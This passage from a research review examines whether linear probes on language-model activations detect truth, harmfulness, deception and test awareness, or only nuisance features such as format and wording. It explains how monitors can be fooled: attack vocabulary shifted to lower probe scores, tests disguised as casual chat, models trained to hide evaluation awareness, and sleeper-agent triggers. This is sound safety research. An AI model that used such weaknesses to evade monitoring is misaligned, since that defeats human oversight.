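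The language model DeepSeek-V3 produced the ordinary requests in benchmark format by sorting the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they needed and rewriting the suitable ones, for example as questions with four options. It was instructed to keep the original task, not to mark the right option and not to present the question as a test. The evaluation prompts in conversational form are the first turns of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

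Length was an obvious confound, because the benchmark prompts had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113. The paper therefore divided the benchmark prompts into 30 bins by length and for each bin drew as many ShareGPT messages as there were prompts, 1,076 in total. This matched the lengths of the two groups used to train the standard probe, but the rewritten requests were still slightly longer and the MuTual turns shorter.

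The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and unedited ShareGPT messages, so format always matched purpose in its training data. The retrained probe was trained on all four groups. Both are logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations using layer 24 activations.

| Format and purpose | Source | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
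|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, evaluation | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational, evaluation | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Conversational, ordinary use | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark, ordinary use | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The second and fourth rows form a reversed test set. The standard probe put all the MuTual prompts below its threshold and 94.5% of the rewritten requests above it. Its AUROC on these two groups is therefore at most about 0.055, so format, or something that comes with it, affects the probe's score more than purpose does.

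Tone doesn't explain the result. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic style without the benchmark template, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluations. Removing the answers that DeepSeek-V3 had added to some of the benchmark-format rewrites raised the share classified as evaluations from 55–70% to about 94%, so those answers had been reducing the measured effect of format.

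### What the retrained probe may have learned

The paper concludes that the retrained probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation. The probe's training data break the link between format and purpose, as decorrelated training did for compliance in lie detectors, but they leave another nuisance that the paper doesn't discuss. All the ordinary requests come from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts do, so a probe that only detected ShareGPT text would classify every prompt correctly.

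The MuTual prompts make this explanation more likely. The paper keeps only the first turn of each dialogue, which it calls an approximation. This removes the reasoning task and leaves the opening of a conversation, with little to indicate a test. The retrained probe still classified 100% of these prompts as evaluations, so it may have learned only what the dialogues look like. The lack of cues also means that the standard probe's 0% on MuTual isn't clearly a mistake about what the model recognised.

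The retrained probe also failed on evaluation prompts from new sources. It classified none of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, although both are benchmarks. The paper concludes that such probes are not general safety monitors. The result also suggests that the probe had not learned to detect a prompt's purpose, since it should then have recognised at least some of these prompts. However, most of them are plain harmful requests that a real user might send, so they may have given the model no indication of a test.

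In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models directly which prompts in the same four groups were evaluations. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model probed above, had 0.491, no better than guessing. The model may represent the purpose of these prompts without being able to report it, or the probes may have used a difference between prompt sources that doesn't help the model answer the question.

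Nayan and colleagues argue that models do have a hidden representation of evaluation that persists when the format changes. They trained probes on SAD prompts and tested them on rewritten versions of held-out SAD prompts. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though the rewrites reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. However, the rewrites still make the same requests, such as asking for a lecture, so their wording may still distinguish them. Noël's classifier separated the original prompts almost perfectly using only their words. Testing a word-count classifier on the same rewrites would show how much of the probes' performance depends on the model's activations.

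The train-test split may also have helped the retrained probe. Each rewritten request has the same content as a ShareGPT message, and both are labelled "ordinary use". The paper describes a standard split, with 80% of the prompts for training and 20% for testing. If the split ignored these matches, about 80% of the rewritten requests in the test set had their originals in the training set, and the probe could have recognised their topics. A grouped split, which keeps each message and its rewrites together, would prevent this but wouldn't remove the difference between sources.

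That requires prompts of both kinds from each source. Students sometimes paste exam questions into a chatbot for help, and these would serve as ordinary requests with benchmark content. A developer could also turn real ShareGPT messages into graded test items. An easier check is to apply the retrained probe to ordinary requests from another collection, such as WildChat. If the probe classified many of them as evaluations, it must have learned something particular to ShareGPT.

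Coherent relabelling would provide a further check without new prompts. Let *T* be 1 for evaluation and −1 for ordinary use, and let *F* be 1 for benchmark format and −1 for conversational format. Each prompt's new label is *T* × *F*, which is positive for benchmark questions and unedited ShareGPT messages and negative for the other two groups. If the groups are equal in size, format doesn't predict the label before or after relabelling, so the test meets the strict definition of targeted label corruption with respect to format.

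If the activations contained only purpose and format as two separate facts, no linear probe could get the labels *T* × *F* right in all four groups, for the same reason as in the earlier example with the word "not". If a new probe learned these labels almost perfectly, the activations would have to distinguish the four groups in some other way, such as by source. The retrained probe's high accuracy on the real labels would then not be evidence that it reads purpose.

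### Stating the purpose in words

When a student and an examiner send the same question, the text doesn't show which of them sent it. One way to vary the purpose without changing the question is to state the purpose in the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* does this with 16 matched pairs of prompts, where one version says "You are talking to a real user" and the other says "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The resulting difference-in-means probe separated chats in WildChat from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models.

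The paper argues that surface features are unlikely to dominate this direction because the training prompts are matched. But the WildChat and MASK prompts used in the test differ in topic, style and length, as the paper acknowledges, so a direction that picked up any of these differences could still do well.

Nemotron 49B provides an accidental reversed test. When the researchers averaged the probe's score over all tokens, its middle layers had an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK, because the direction of the decision rule had been set on GSM8K and TruthfulQA and was wrong for MASK. A probe that detected evaluation should put all three benchmarks on the same side of WildChat, so the probe at these layers must have responded to something that MASK doesn't share with the other two.

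The pairs also change two things at once, since "real" becomes "AI" and "user" becomes "evaluator". A direction built from them may partly distinguish humans from machines. Adding prompts with "a real evaluator" and "an AI user" would separate the two changes.

Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Two directions from the same pair, built on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37. The choice of pair also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of tests. Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. The probe therefore also picks up the particular words that announce the test, even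 when the task text is matched.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, based the labels on whether the model itself recognized an evaluation, instead of taking them from the dataset. They trained Qwen 3.5 27B on synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the sign but stop mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They then gave the model the same questions with different statements of purpose in the system prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign.

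| Prompts | No purpose stated | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 2.8 | 51.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

The questions are the same across each row, so their format can't explain the differences between columns. The sign is still an imperfect measure of belief, because the model has learned a rule that connects the sign with evaluation and may treat "not an evaluation" as an instruction to leave it out. "Deployment" has little effect, perhaps because, as Donnelly and colleagues point out, a model can be in deployment and under evaluation at once.

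When nobody states the purpose, the sign mostly follows format. It appears on nearly all MMLU questions but seldom on HarmBench or IFEval, which are benchmarks too. Across prompts, its appearance correlated with the original model's remarks that something looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not with its suspicions that someone was testing its behaviour (−0.09). The training may have strengthened this pattern, because Donnelly and colleagues kept only the benchmark examples where the sign appeared and the WildChat examples where it did not.

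They also tested whether ten linear probes, all built on the original model, could predict the sign before the model wrote it. They tested each of four datasets separately, so that differences between datasets couldn't raise a probe's score. The probe built from the same 16 pairs as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* had AUROCs of 0.477, 0.494 and 0.443 on three of them. On the fourth, BBH, it reached 0.931, but whether a BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The best of the ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661.

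These results are a reason for caution about probes that have only been shown to separate benchmarks from chats. They don't prove that such probes fail on ordinary models, since the training may have changed how this model represents evaluation. When Donnelly and colleagues added the direction from the 16 pairs to the activations, the sign appeared on 40.8% of HarmBench prompts instead of 5.0%. As with truth probes, the direction influenced the output without being a good detector.

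### When format is evidence of a test

A model that has to guess whether it is being tested ought to use format as evidence. Suppose that half of all prompts are tests, and that lettered options appear in 60% of tests and 3% of ordinary requests. The probability that a prompt with lettered options is a test is then

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.03) ≈ 0.95.

A model that reasoned well would judge most of the rewritten ShareGPT requests to be tests. The standard probe's 94.5% is therefore an error if the probe is meant to detect the prompt's real purpose, but it could be correct if the probe is meant to detect what the model believes the purpose to be. The right answer also depends on how common the model expects tests to be. If only one prompt in a thousand were a test, the same options would raise the probability that a prompt is a test to just 2%.

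The choice of target depends on the use. Sorting logs into tests and real conversations requires the actual purpose of each prompt, while checking whether a safety test looks realistic requires the model's estimate of that purpose. For the second use, it matters that lettered options reveal the test.

Holding format fixed therefore removes some of the evidence the model uses to estimate a prompt's purpose. A probe that reads this estimate should respond to format, so a response to format doesn't rule out that the probe reads the estimate. Such a probe differs from a format probe in how it responds when the model has other information about the purpose.

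| Comparison | Probe for the model's estimate | Probe for format | Probe for the word "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, "this is an evaluation" against "this is not an evaluation" | Higher for the first | No difference | No difference |
| Benchmark against conversational format, no purpose stated | Higher for benchmark format | Higher for benchmark format | No difference |
| Benchmark against conversational format, both with "this is not an evaluation" | Little difference | Higher for benchmark format | No difference |

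The sign in Donnelly and colleagues' model behaves roughly like the first of these probes. When no purpose is stated, it is far more common on MMLU than on WildChat, and when the stated purpose is "not an evaluation", it almost disappears from both. Researchers could run the same comparisons on the probes.

The predictions in the last row hold only if the model treats the statement as true. Real users rarely say that they are not testing a chatbot, so the model might treat the statement as evidence of a test. An earlier exchange in which a student mentions an upcoming exam and asks for help with practice questions would be more convincing, and it would also give an ordinary reason for the multiple-choice format.

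## Editing the nuisance and leaving the concept alone

Another test keeps the target concept and changes one nuisance, which complements removing the harm from a request or stating a different purpose. If a probe reads only the concept, its score should not change. Klein ran this test on many probes, mostly for sentiment and occupation, which are easier to hold fixed during an edit than truth or harm.

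### Measuring the response to a nuisance

If a target *T* and a nuisance *N* are each 0 or 1, the scores *T* and *T* + 0.5*N* both have an AUROC of 1 for predicting *T*, but editing *N* changes only the second score.

Klein compares ordinary AUROC with three measures of nuisance reliance. Leakage holds the target fixed and measures how well the score predicts the nuisance:

Leak = ½ Σₜ |AUROC(*s* → *N* | *T* = *t*) − 0.5|, with *t* = 0 and 1.

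Conflict is the AUROC on a reversed test set:

Conflict = AUROC(*s* → *T* | *T* ≠ *N*).

Counterfactual sensitivity requires edits. Let *x* be the activation for the original text and *x*′ the activation after an edit to the nuisance alone. Let *d* be 1 if the edit changes *N* from 0 to 1, and −1 if it does the opposite. Then

CF_N = mean of *d*(*s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*)) / Δ_T,

where Δ_T is the gap between the average scores of the two target classes, in data where the nuisance is equally common in both. A CF_N of 0.5 means that changing the nuisance moves the score half as far as changing the class would.

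The following table applies these measures to noiseless scores. For the ordinary AUROC, the nuisance agrees with the target in 90% of the examples.

| Score | AUROC | Leak | Conflict | CF_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *T* + 0.5*N* | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *T* + 1.5*N* | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Leak and Conflict depend only on how the score ranks examples. Without noise, Leak jumps to its maximum as soon as the nuisance has any weight, and Conflict collapses only when the nuisance outweighs the target. CF_N measures the weight itself. Because CF_N is a signed average, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, so Klein also reports the average absolute shift, |CF_N|.

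### Edits, judges and placebos

Klein's four main settings use three collections of text.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Editor | Edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | People | 41% of 210 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | Language model | 93% of 1,561 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | Language model | 58% of 1,427 |
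| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | Language model | 68% of 1,083 |

In the biographies, the edits swap pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In the Amazon reviews, removing a negation might turn "doesn't work" into "fails", and adding the first person might turn "Would recommend" into "I would recommend".

Two language models judged each pair without knowing which text was the edit or what the edit was meant to change. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found the target unchanged, no loss of fluency and no other major change in meaning. The nuisance also had to change, and Klein checked this with a word list for the Amazon reviews and with the judges elsewhere. Klein then compared the judges with existing human labels for the restaurant reviews. The rule rejected 84% of the failed edits but also half of the good ones, and 94% of the pairs it accepted were correct.

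Even an edit that changes nothing of interest moves an activation a little. Klein measured this with placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. The median |CF_N| for placebos was between 0.01 and 0.06, so a nuisance edit has to move the score by clearly more than that to count as evidence.

This baseline is probably too low for the restaurant reviews, as Klein acknowledges, because people rewrote more of the text than a synonym swap does. A fairer placebo would be an edit that rewrites the food sentence just as heavily but keeps the opinion. The collection may already contain such edits, since 89 of those that Klein checked against human labels failed to change the opinion the writer meant to change.

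Nuisance edits also need variety. In Noël's comparison of ways to announce an evaluation, varying the announcements could fix the measurement, while collecting more tasks couldn't.

### Equally accurate probes can differ several-fold

Klein trained 70 ordinary probes per setting on each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes differed in layer, fitting method and how strongly the fit penalised large weights. The nuisance agreed with the target in 90% of training examples. The ranges below cover only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

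| Setting | Best AUROC, Qwen | CF_N, Qwen | CF_N, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Biographies, gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Amazon, first person | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Rewriting what a reviewer thought of the food moved Qwen's "service" score more than halfway to the other class, even for the least sensitive of these probes. Only nine probes qualified in that setting, so the exact range is uncertain. For the biographies, 65 qualified, and someone choosing among them by AUROC could have picked a probe with a gender effect of 0.09 or 0.42 without knowing it. The rank correlation between AUROC and CF_N ran from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings, so a higher AUROC can go with either a larger or a smaller CF_N.

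The two Amazon settings help show that a probe can come to rely on a nuisance through its training sample, even if the nuisance has nothing to do with the concept elsewhere. In the original reviews, 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones contain a negation, while about two thirds of both use the first person. Yet when Klein's training data tied each nuisance equally closely to opinion, the median effect was larger for first person (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06).

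Decorrelated training, in which the nuisance is equally common in both classes, removed most of the systematic effect. CF_N for the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both Amazon settings, but on the restaurant reviews it still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 for Qwen. The effect on individual reviews was often larger, with a median |CF_N| of 0.25 compared with a signed median of 0.07.

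Geometry explains some of the remaining effect. Let the activation be *T***a** + *N***b**, as before, but with **a** and **b** overlapping rather than perpendicular. On decorrelated data, a difference-in-means probe finds **a**. An edit that adds **b** then moves the score by **a** · **b**. If both have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.7, CF_N is 0.7 even though the nuisance never predicted the label. Klein measured similarities of 0.65 to 0.83 between the service and food directions, perhaps because both include general approval.

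The direction **a** − 0.7**b** would avoid this, since it is perpendicular to **b** and still separates the classes. Logistic regression can move towards such a direction, and on the restaurant reviews it picked up much less of the overlap. Difference-in-means probes can't make this adjustment, which matters because researchers often use them for truth and test awareness.

Klein also tried removing the nuisance direction before fitting a logistic probe, estimating it separately within each target class so that the target's direction doesn't get mixed in. On the biographies with Qwen, CF_N fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while AUROC remained equivalent. Choosing an ordinary probe by its Conflict score also helped where the usual choice was sensitive to the nuisance. On the restaurant reviews with Qwen, this lowered CF_N from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced AUROC by 0.012. Both methods need nuisance labels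 but no edited texts.

A further test on online comments comes closer to harmfulness, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. After training on correlated data, the most accurate probes had Conflict scores below 0.5, so they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mention neither. Both judges accepted only 13% of the edits in one direction and 29% in the other, mostly because naming a different group changed the claim. For example, "The baker discriminated against the gay couple" changes meaning when the couple is straight. When the concept and nuisance are this hard to separate, a reversed test set may be the only practical option.

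### Why a full response to target edits is not enough

For the restaurant reviews, Klein also used edits that changed only the opinion of the service. All of the most accurate probes responded fully to these edits, shifting by 0.84 to 1.19 times the class gap. The same probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across the two models and the training mixtures.

If **w** is the probe's direction, a target edit that changes the activation by **a** moves the score by **w** · **a**, and a nuisance edit that changes it by **b** moves the score by **w** · **b**. A large **w** · **a** does not limit the size of **w** · **b**, so a probe that responds strongly to the target can also respond strongly to the nuisance.

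Dividing by the class gap makes the target response even less informative. The score 0.1*T* + *N* is almost entirely nuisance, but its relative response to the target is exactly 1, because its class gap on decorrelated data and its change under a target edit are both 0.1. Its CF_N is 10. A relative response near 1 mostly confirms that the edit changed the activation the way a real class difference does. So a harmfulness score that falls when someone removes the harm may still depend heavily on style.

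### Relying on a nuisance without needing it

A probe can use a nuisance even when the concept alone gives 100% accuracy. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this happens in classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, provided that the nuisance also separates the examples nearest the boundary.

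Four examples, each a pair (concept, nuisance), show why. Two are hard, (1, 1) with a positive label and (−1, −1) with a negative one. Two are easy, (3, −1) with a positive label and (−3, 1) with a negative one. The sign of the concept matches the label in all four, but the sign of the nuisance matches only in the hard pair. A classifier that reads the concept alone has a margin of 1. One that weights both equally, with the direction (1, 1)/√2, has a margin of 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 on all four examples. No direction has a larger margin, so the maximum-margin classifier reads the nuisance as much as the concept.

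The earlier argument about the new lie detector from von Klinski and colleagues was that a minority of conflicting examples can stop logistic regression from using compliance. That calculation put all the examples equally far from the boundary. Here half of the examples conflict, but the classifier still uses the nuisance because the conflicting ones are easy. Logistic regression also tends towards the largest margin, so the earlier argument requires conflicting examples that are at least as hard as the rest of the training data.

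To measure the problem, Kumar and colleagues compare a classifier's accuracy *A* on the examples that break the correlation with the accuracy *A*\* of a clean classifier, which they train on data where the nuisance never varies. Their spuriousness score is

ψ = |1 − *A*/*A*\*|.

They also ran an early version of the nuisance edit. The task was to detect number words in artificial sentences, with sentence length as the nuisance. They changed the length and measured how much the predicted probability shifted. The shift correlated with ψ at 0.83. This gives some support for using examples that break the correlation between concept and nuisance when clean edits are unavailable, though sentence length is much easier to edit than most nuisances.

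### Truth probes on reworded statements

The wording of a statement is a nuisance variable for a truth probe as long as the meaning stays the same. Results on rewording differ widely. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an honesty direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA questions in their original form but only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded ones. Swapping individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back, so the amount of rewording hardly mattered.

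*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 for a probe of correctness on reworded answers to new questions, a drop of 7.2%. But the rewordings only add an opening such as "To be precise" to an otherwise unchanged answer. This much milder edit rules out little except that the probe depends on how the answer begins.

When a fixed probe fails on reworded text, either the probe relied on the wording or the model represents truth differently in the new text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the second possibility by training new probes on the altered text. Across ten models and four datasets, they altered sentences by adding typos and stray punctuation, putting them in Yoda's word order, translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them.

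A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements before the text was altered. The score fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less likely under the model. Translation also lowered the score, but without making the text less likely. Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on how closely a statement resembles the model's training data, since even a probe trained on the altered text can't recover the original score.

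Robustness here is the slope of AUROC against the unlikelihood of the text. With a small neural network as the probe, the slope was −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, so the conclusion hardly applies to Gemma. The comparison between models is shaky, however, because equal losses of AUROC can give very different slopes if the same typos make text only slightly less likely for one model and much less likely for another.

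The drop could also have causes other than a brittle representation. A typo in a city's name can remove information the statement needs. Lost information can't be the whole explanation, though, because stray punctuation leaves every letter in place and still lowered the AUROC. Haller and colleagues also chose the layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a garbled sentence takes more layers to process, truth might still be readable in later layers.

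Negation had no effect on the new probes, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann's fixed probes fell below chance on negated statements. Haller and colleagues reasonably attribute that earlier failure to the probes, but their result doesn't show that the model represents truth independently of negation. If every training statement contains "not", a probe can read whether the city and country belong together and reverse the answer.

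Retraining a probe can also make it fail. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, with instructions to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained truth probes only on conversations with the ally, where the true bit is also the answer the model should give, and tested them on conversations with the rival. Across 14 versions of the instructions, AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for probes retrained for each version and from 0.875 to 1.000 for a single fixed probe.

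For one version, the retrained and fixed probes were both perfect on new conversations with the ally, but on the same conversations with the rival, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986. The activations were identical, so the whole difference came from the probes. Haller and colleagues' probes are less exposed to this problem because their training and test statements had the same kind of alteration.

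A fixed probe isn't always better than a retrained one. In another of Jayabahu's tests, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, fixed probes fell to 0.282 and retrained ones reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores, and comparing them helps narrow down the cause of a drop.

| Fixed probe on edited text | New probe trained on edited text | Most likely source of the drop |
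|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | The direction of the original probe |
| Falls | Falls | The model's representation, or information lost in the edit |
| Holds | Falls | The new probe's training |

### Corrupting the nuisance labels

The reverse of targeted label corruption is to corrupt the nuisance labels and leave the concept labels correct. This can't affect an ordinary probe, which isn't trained on nuisance labels, but it can test methods that use those labels to keep the nuisance out of the probe, such as the one in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

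Karlekar and colleagues' method, CARE, fits one direction that all values of the nuisance share, plus a perpendicular correction for each value. In one task, the concept is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the nuisance is whether that subject is simple ("The grandfather") or longer ("The grandfather that the father visits"). The concept and nuisance agreed in 95% of the training data. When the researchers reversed this link in the test data, the accuracy of an ordinary logistic probe on GPT-2 fell from 93.2% to 19.2%, while that of CARE's shared direction fell from 99.4% to 84.5%.

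They then flipped a growing share of the nuisance labels, separately within each combination of concept and nuisance, and retrained. The results below are for the reversed test data. Similarity is the absolute cosine between the retrained direction and the direction learned from correct labels.

| | GPT-2, correct labels | GPT-2, half flipped | Ministral 3B, correct labels | Ministral 3B, half flipped |
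|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, shared direction | 83.5% | 88.0% | 77.6% | 75.0% |
| Similarity, shared direction | 1 | 0.978 | 1 | 0.868 |
| Similarity, corrections | 1 | 0.742 | 1 | 0.243 |

Karlekar and colleagues expected this pattern. The corrections depend on the nuisance labels, so they get worse as the labels do. The shared direction stays stable because it captures the part of the concept that doesn't vary.

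The result also makes it unclear why the method works. With half of the labels flipped in every group, the nuisance labels carry no information. If CARE needed them to keep the nuisance out of its shared direction, accuracy should have dropped towards the ordinary probe's 19.2% on GPT-2 and 7.2% on Ministral. It barely changed on Ministral and rose on GPT-2. Something else must keep the nuisance out, perhaps the requirement that the corrections be perpendicular to the shared direction and of equal length. On Ministral, adding the corrections back lowered accuracy to about 5% with or without flipped labels, as expected if they had absorbed the nuisance either way. Fitting two perpendicular directions of equal length without any nuisance labels would test this explanation.

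## Arguments for and against making the test standard

In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* set out six standards for research with probes. Researchers should compare each probe with a control task, prefer simple probes, test whether the model uses the information the probe reads, show results at every layer, separate claims that information can be decoded from claims that the model uses it, and repeat the experiment with other random seeds and data splits. None of these standards requires a test against a named nuisance variable. The control task comes closest, but it uses random labels, so it can't distinguish a truth probe from a likelihood probe.

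Some studies add stricter splits. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests probes that detect corrupted values, such as a number that is off by one. Holding out whole problems changed the AUROC by at most 0.003, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91 for a type of error missing from the training data. The probes therefore did not recognise only the surface traces of their training errors, though they could still have relied on a trace common to all types of error.

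Companies that build probes for deployment report error rates. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a probe from the company Reflection AI caught 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of benign conversations. A language model that read the text caught 72.7%. These figures don't show whose conversations cause the false alarms. If 4% of benign conversations came from professional security testers, a monitor could flag all of them and 1% of the other benign conversations and still stay under 5%.

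Kramár and colleagues measure separate error rates for the Gemini probes on attacks, jailbreaks, long conversations, ordinary traffic and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that are difficult to tell from attacks. The false-alarm rate on hard negatives already tests whether the probes mistake hacking vocabulary for an attack.

### What a standard would add

Other fields expect evidence that a measure is distinct from related measures, a property psychologists call discriminant validity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a depression measure, which should be shown to measure something distinct from anxiety. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) proposes a "Validity Card" for social measures built from text embeddings. At minimum, the card would include evidence that the measure isn't just a proxy for topic or style.

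Klein makes a similar proposal for probes. Under it, anyone who claims that a direction measures a concept should name the plausible nuisance variables, report how the score depends on each, and, where possible, edit each one without changing the others.

The main argument for requiring label corruption tests is that high held-out accuracy has hidden how strongly truth, harmfulness and evaluation-awareness probes respond to features other than the ones they are meant to detect. Lie detectors for Llama ranked answers by whether they followed a formatting rule, harmfulness probes flagged most harmless rewrites of harmful prompts, and an evaluation-awareness probe classified ordinary requests as tests when they were put in benchmark format.

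Such errors can also falsely reassure developers. Suppose one takes a low evaluation-awareness score as evidence that a model behaved well without recognising the test. If the probe reads format, the score will be low on any test written as a casual chat, even if the model recognises it.

The tests take little work by comparison. A within-group shuffle reuses saved activations, so it only requires fitting some more linear classifiers. Reducing a probe's reliance on a nuisance can also have little effect on its performance. When Klein's candidates included probes with the nuisance direction removed, choosing among them by score on a reversed set lowered nuisance sensitivity in all four main settings and both models, with an average AUROC loss of at most 0.007.

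### Nuisances that nobody has named

A probe can pass every test it is given and still fail for a reason those tests don't cover. The follow-up-question probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested on Gemma 4 passed all three reversed sets but failed on answers given in character. Klein therefore treats a pass as necessary evidence that a probe measures the concept, but not as proof.

Adding tests reduces this risk slowly. Suppose the probe passes tests on ten nuisances drawn at random from a large pool. If it would fail on a share *p* of the pool, the probability of ten passes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. Ten passes therefore don't rule out failure on a quarter of the pool. The real uncertainty is greater because the nuisances people think of aren't a random sample.

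Researchers should therefore word their claims narrowly, for example "this score follows truth rather than likelihood or compliance". They should still run the tests, because a study that tests for no specific nuisance leaves both the known and the unknown ones unchecked. Once one team has discovered a nuisance, every later team can test for it.

### Monitors that are useful without being specific

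*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger such as the year 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues compared the model's activations for "yes" and "no" after a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" The resulting direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. They think it works because inputs with and without the trigger lie so far apart that many directions separate them. If so, the result is not evidence that the probe reads danger, although the probe still detects the triggered behaviour.

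An unspecific probe stays useful only while its cue predicts the target. If a phrase appears in 95% of attacks and 2% of benign requests, a probe that reads the phrase catches 95% of attacks with a 2% false-positive rate. If attackers start using the phrase as rarely as everyone else does, the probe catches only 2% of attacks. The original AUROC doesn't measure this risk. People who misuse models have a reason to look for such changes, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

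Adding a second check doesn't remove the problem. Kramár and colleagues combine a probe with a language model that decides the cases where the probe is uncertain. When about 8% of cases went to the language model, the combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, although the error bars are wide. But the system uses the probe's classification whenever the score is very high or very low. If a nuisance lowers an attack's score far enough, the system won't pass the attack to the language model.

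For a monitor, requiring developers to publish the results therefore makes more sense than setting a pass mark. An operator may reasonably deploy a probe that partly relies on attack vocabulary, but should know that a change in vocabulary could disable it.

### Deception and truth may be several concepts

A specificity test needs a target concept, and "deception" may be too broad to be one. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They built each one, like the Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe, by comparing the same true statements after an honest and a dishonest system prompt. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of layer, statements or tokens explained at most 2.7% each. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

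Natarajan and colleagues also wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. They compared the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best kind of deception for each dataset, chosen from the test results | 0.797 | 0.108 |

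They conclude that an organisation should decide which kind of deception worries it and build a probe for that kind. The gain of 0.108 is optimistic, because choosing the best of many probes from the test results also rewards luck, but some of the gain is probably real. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Probes matched their intended kinds of deception less reliably. On artificial data for each kind, the matching probe ranked in the top three for only 8 of the 16 kinds.

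Natarajan and colleagues also infer that these probes detect an intention to deceive, because the prompts matter so much more than the statements. The training method would produce that result even if the probes detected only the prompts' wording. Only the prompts differ between the classes. The same statements follow both prompts, so their contribution to the activations largely cancels in the comparison.

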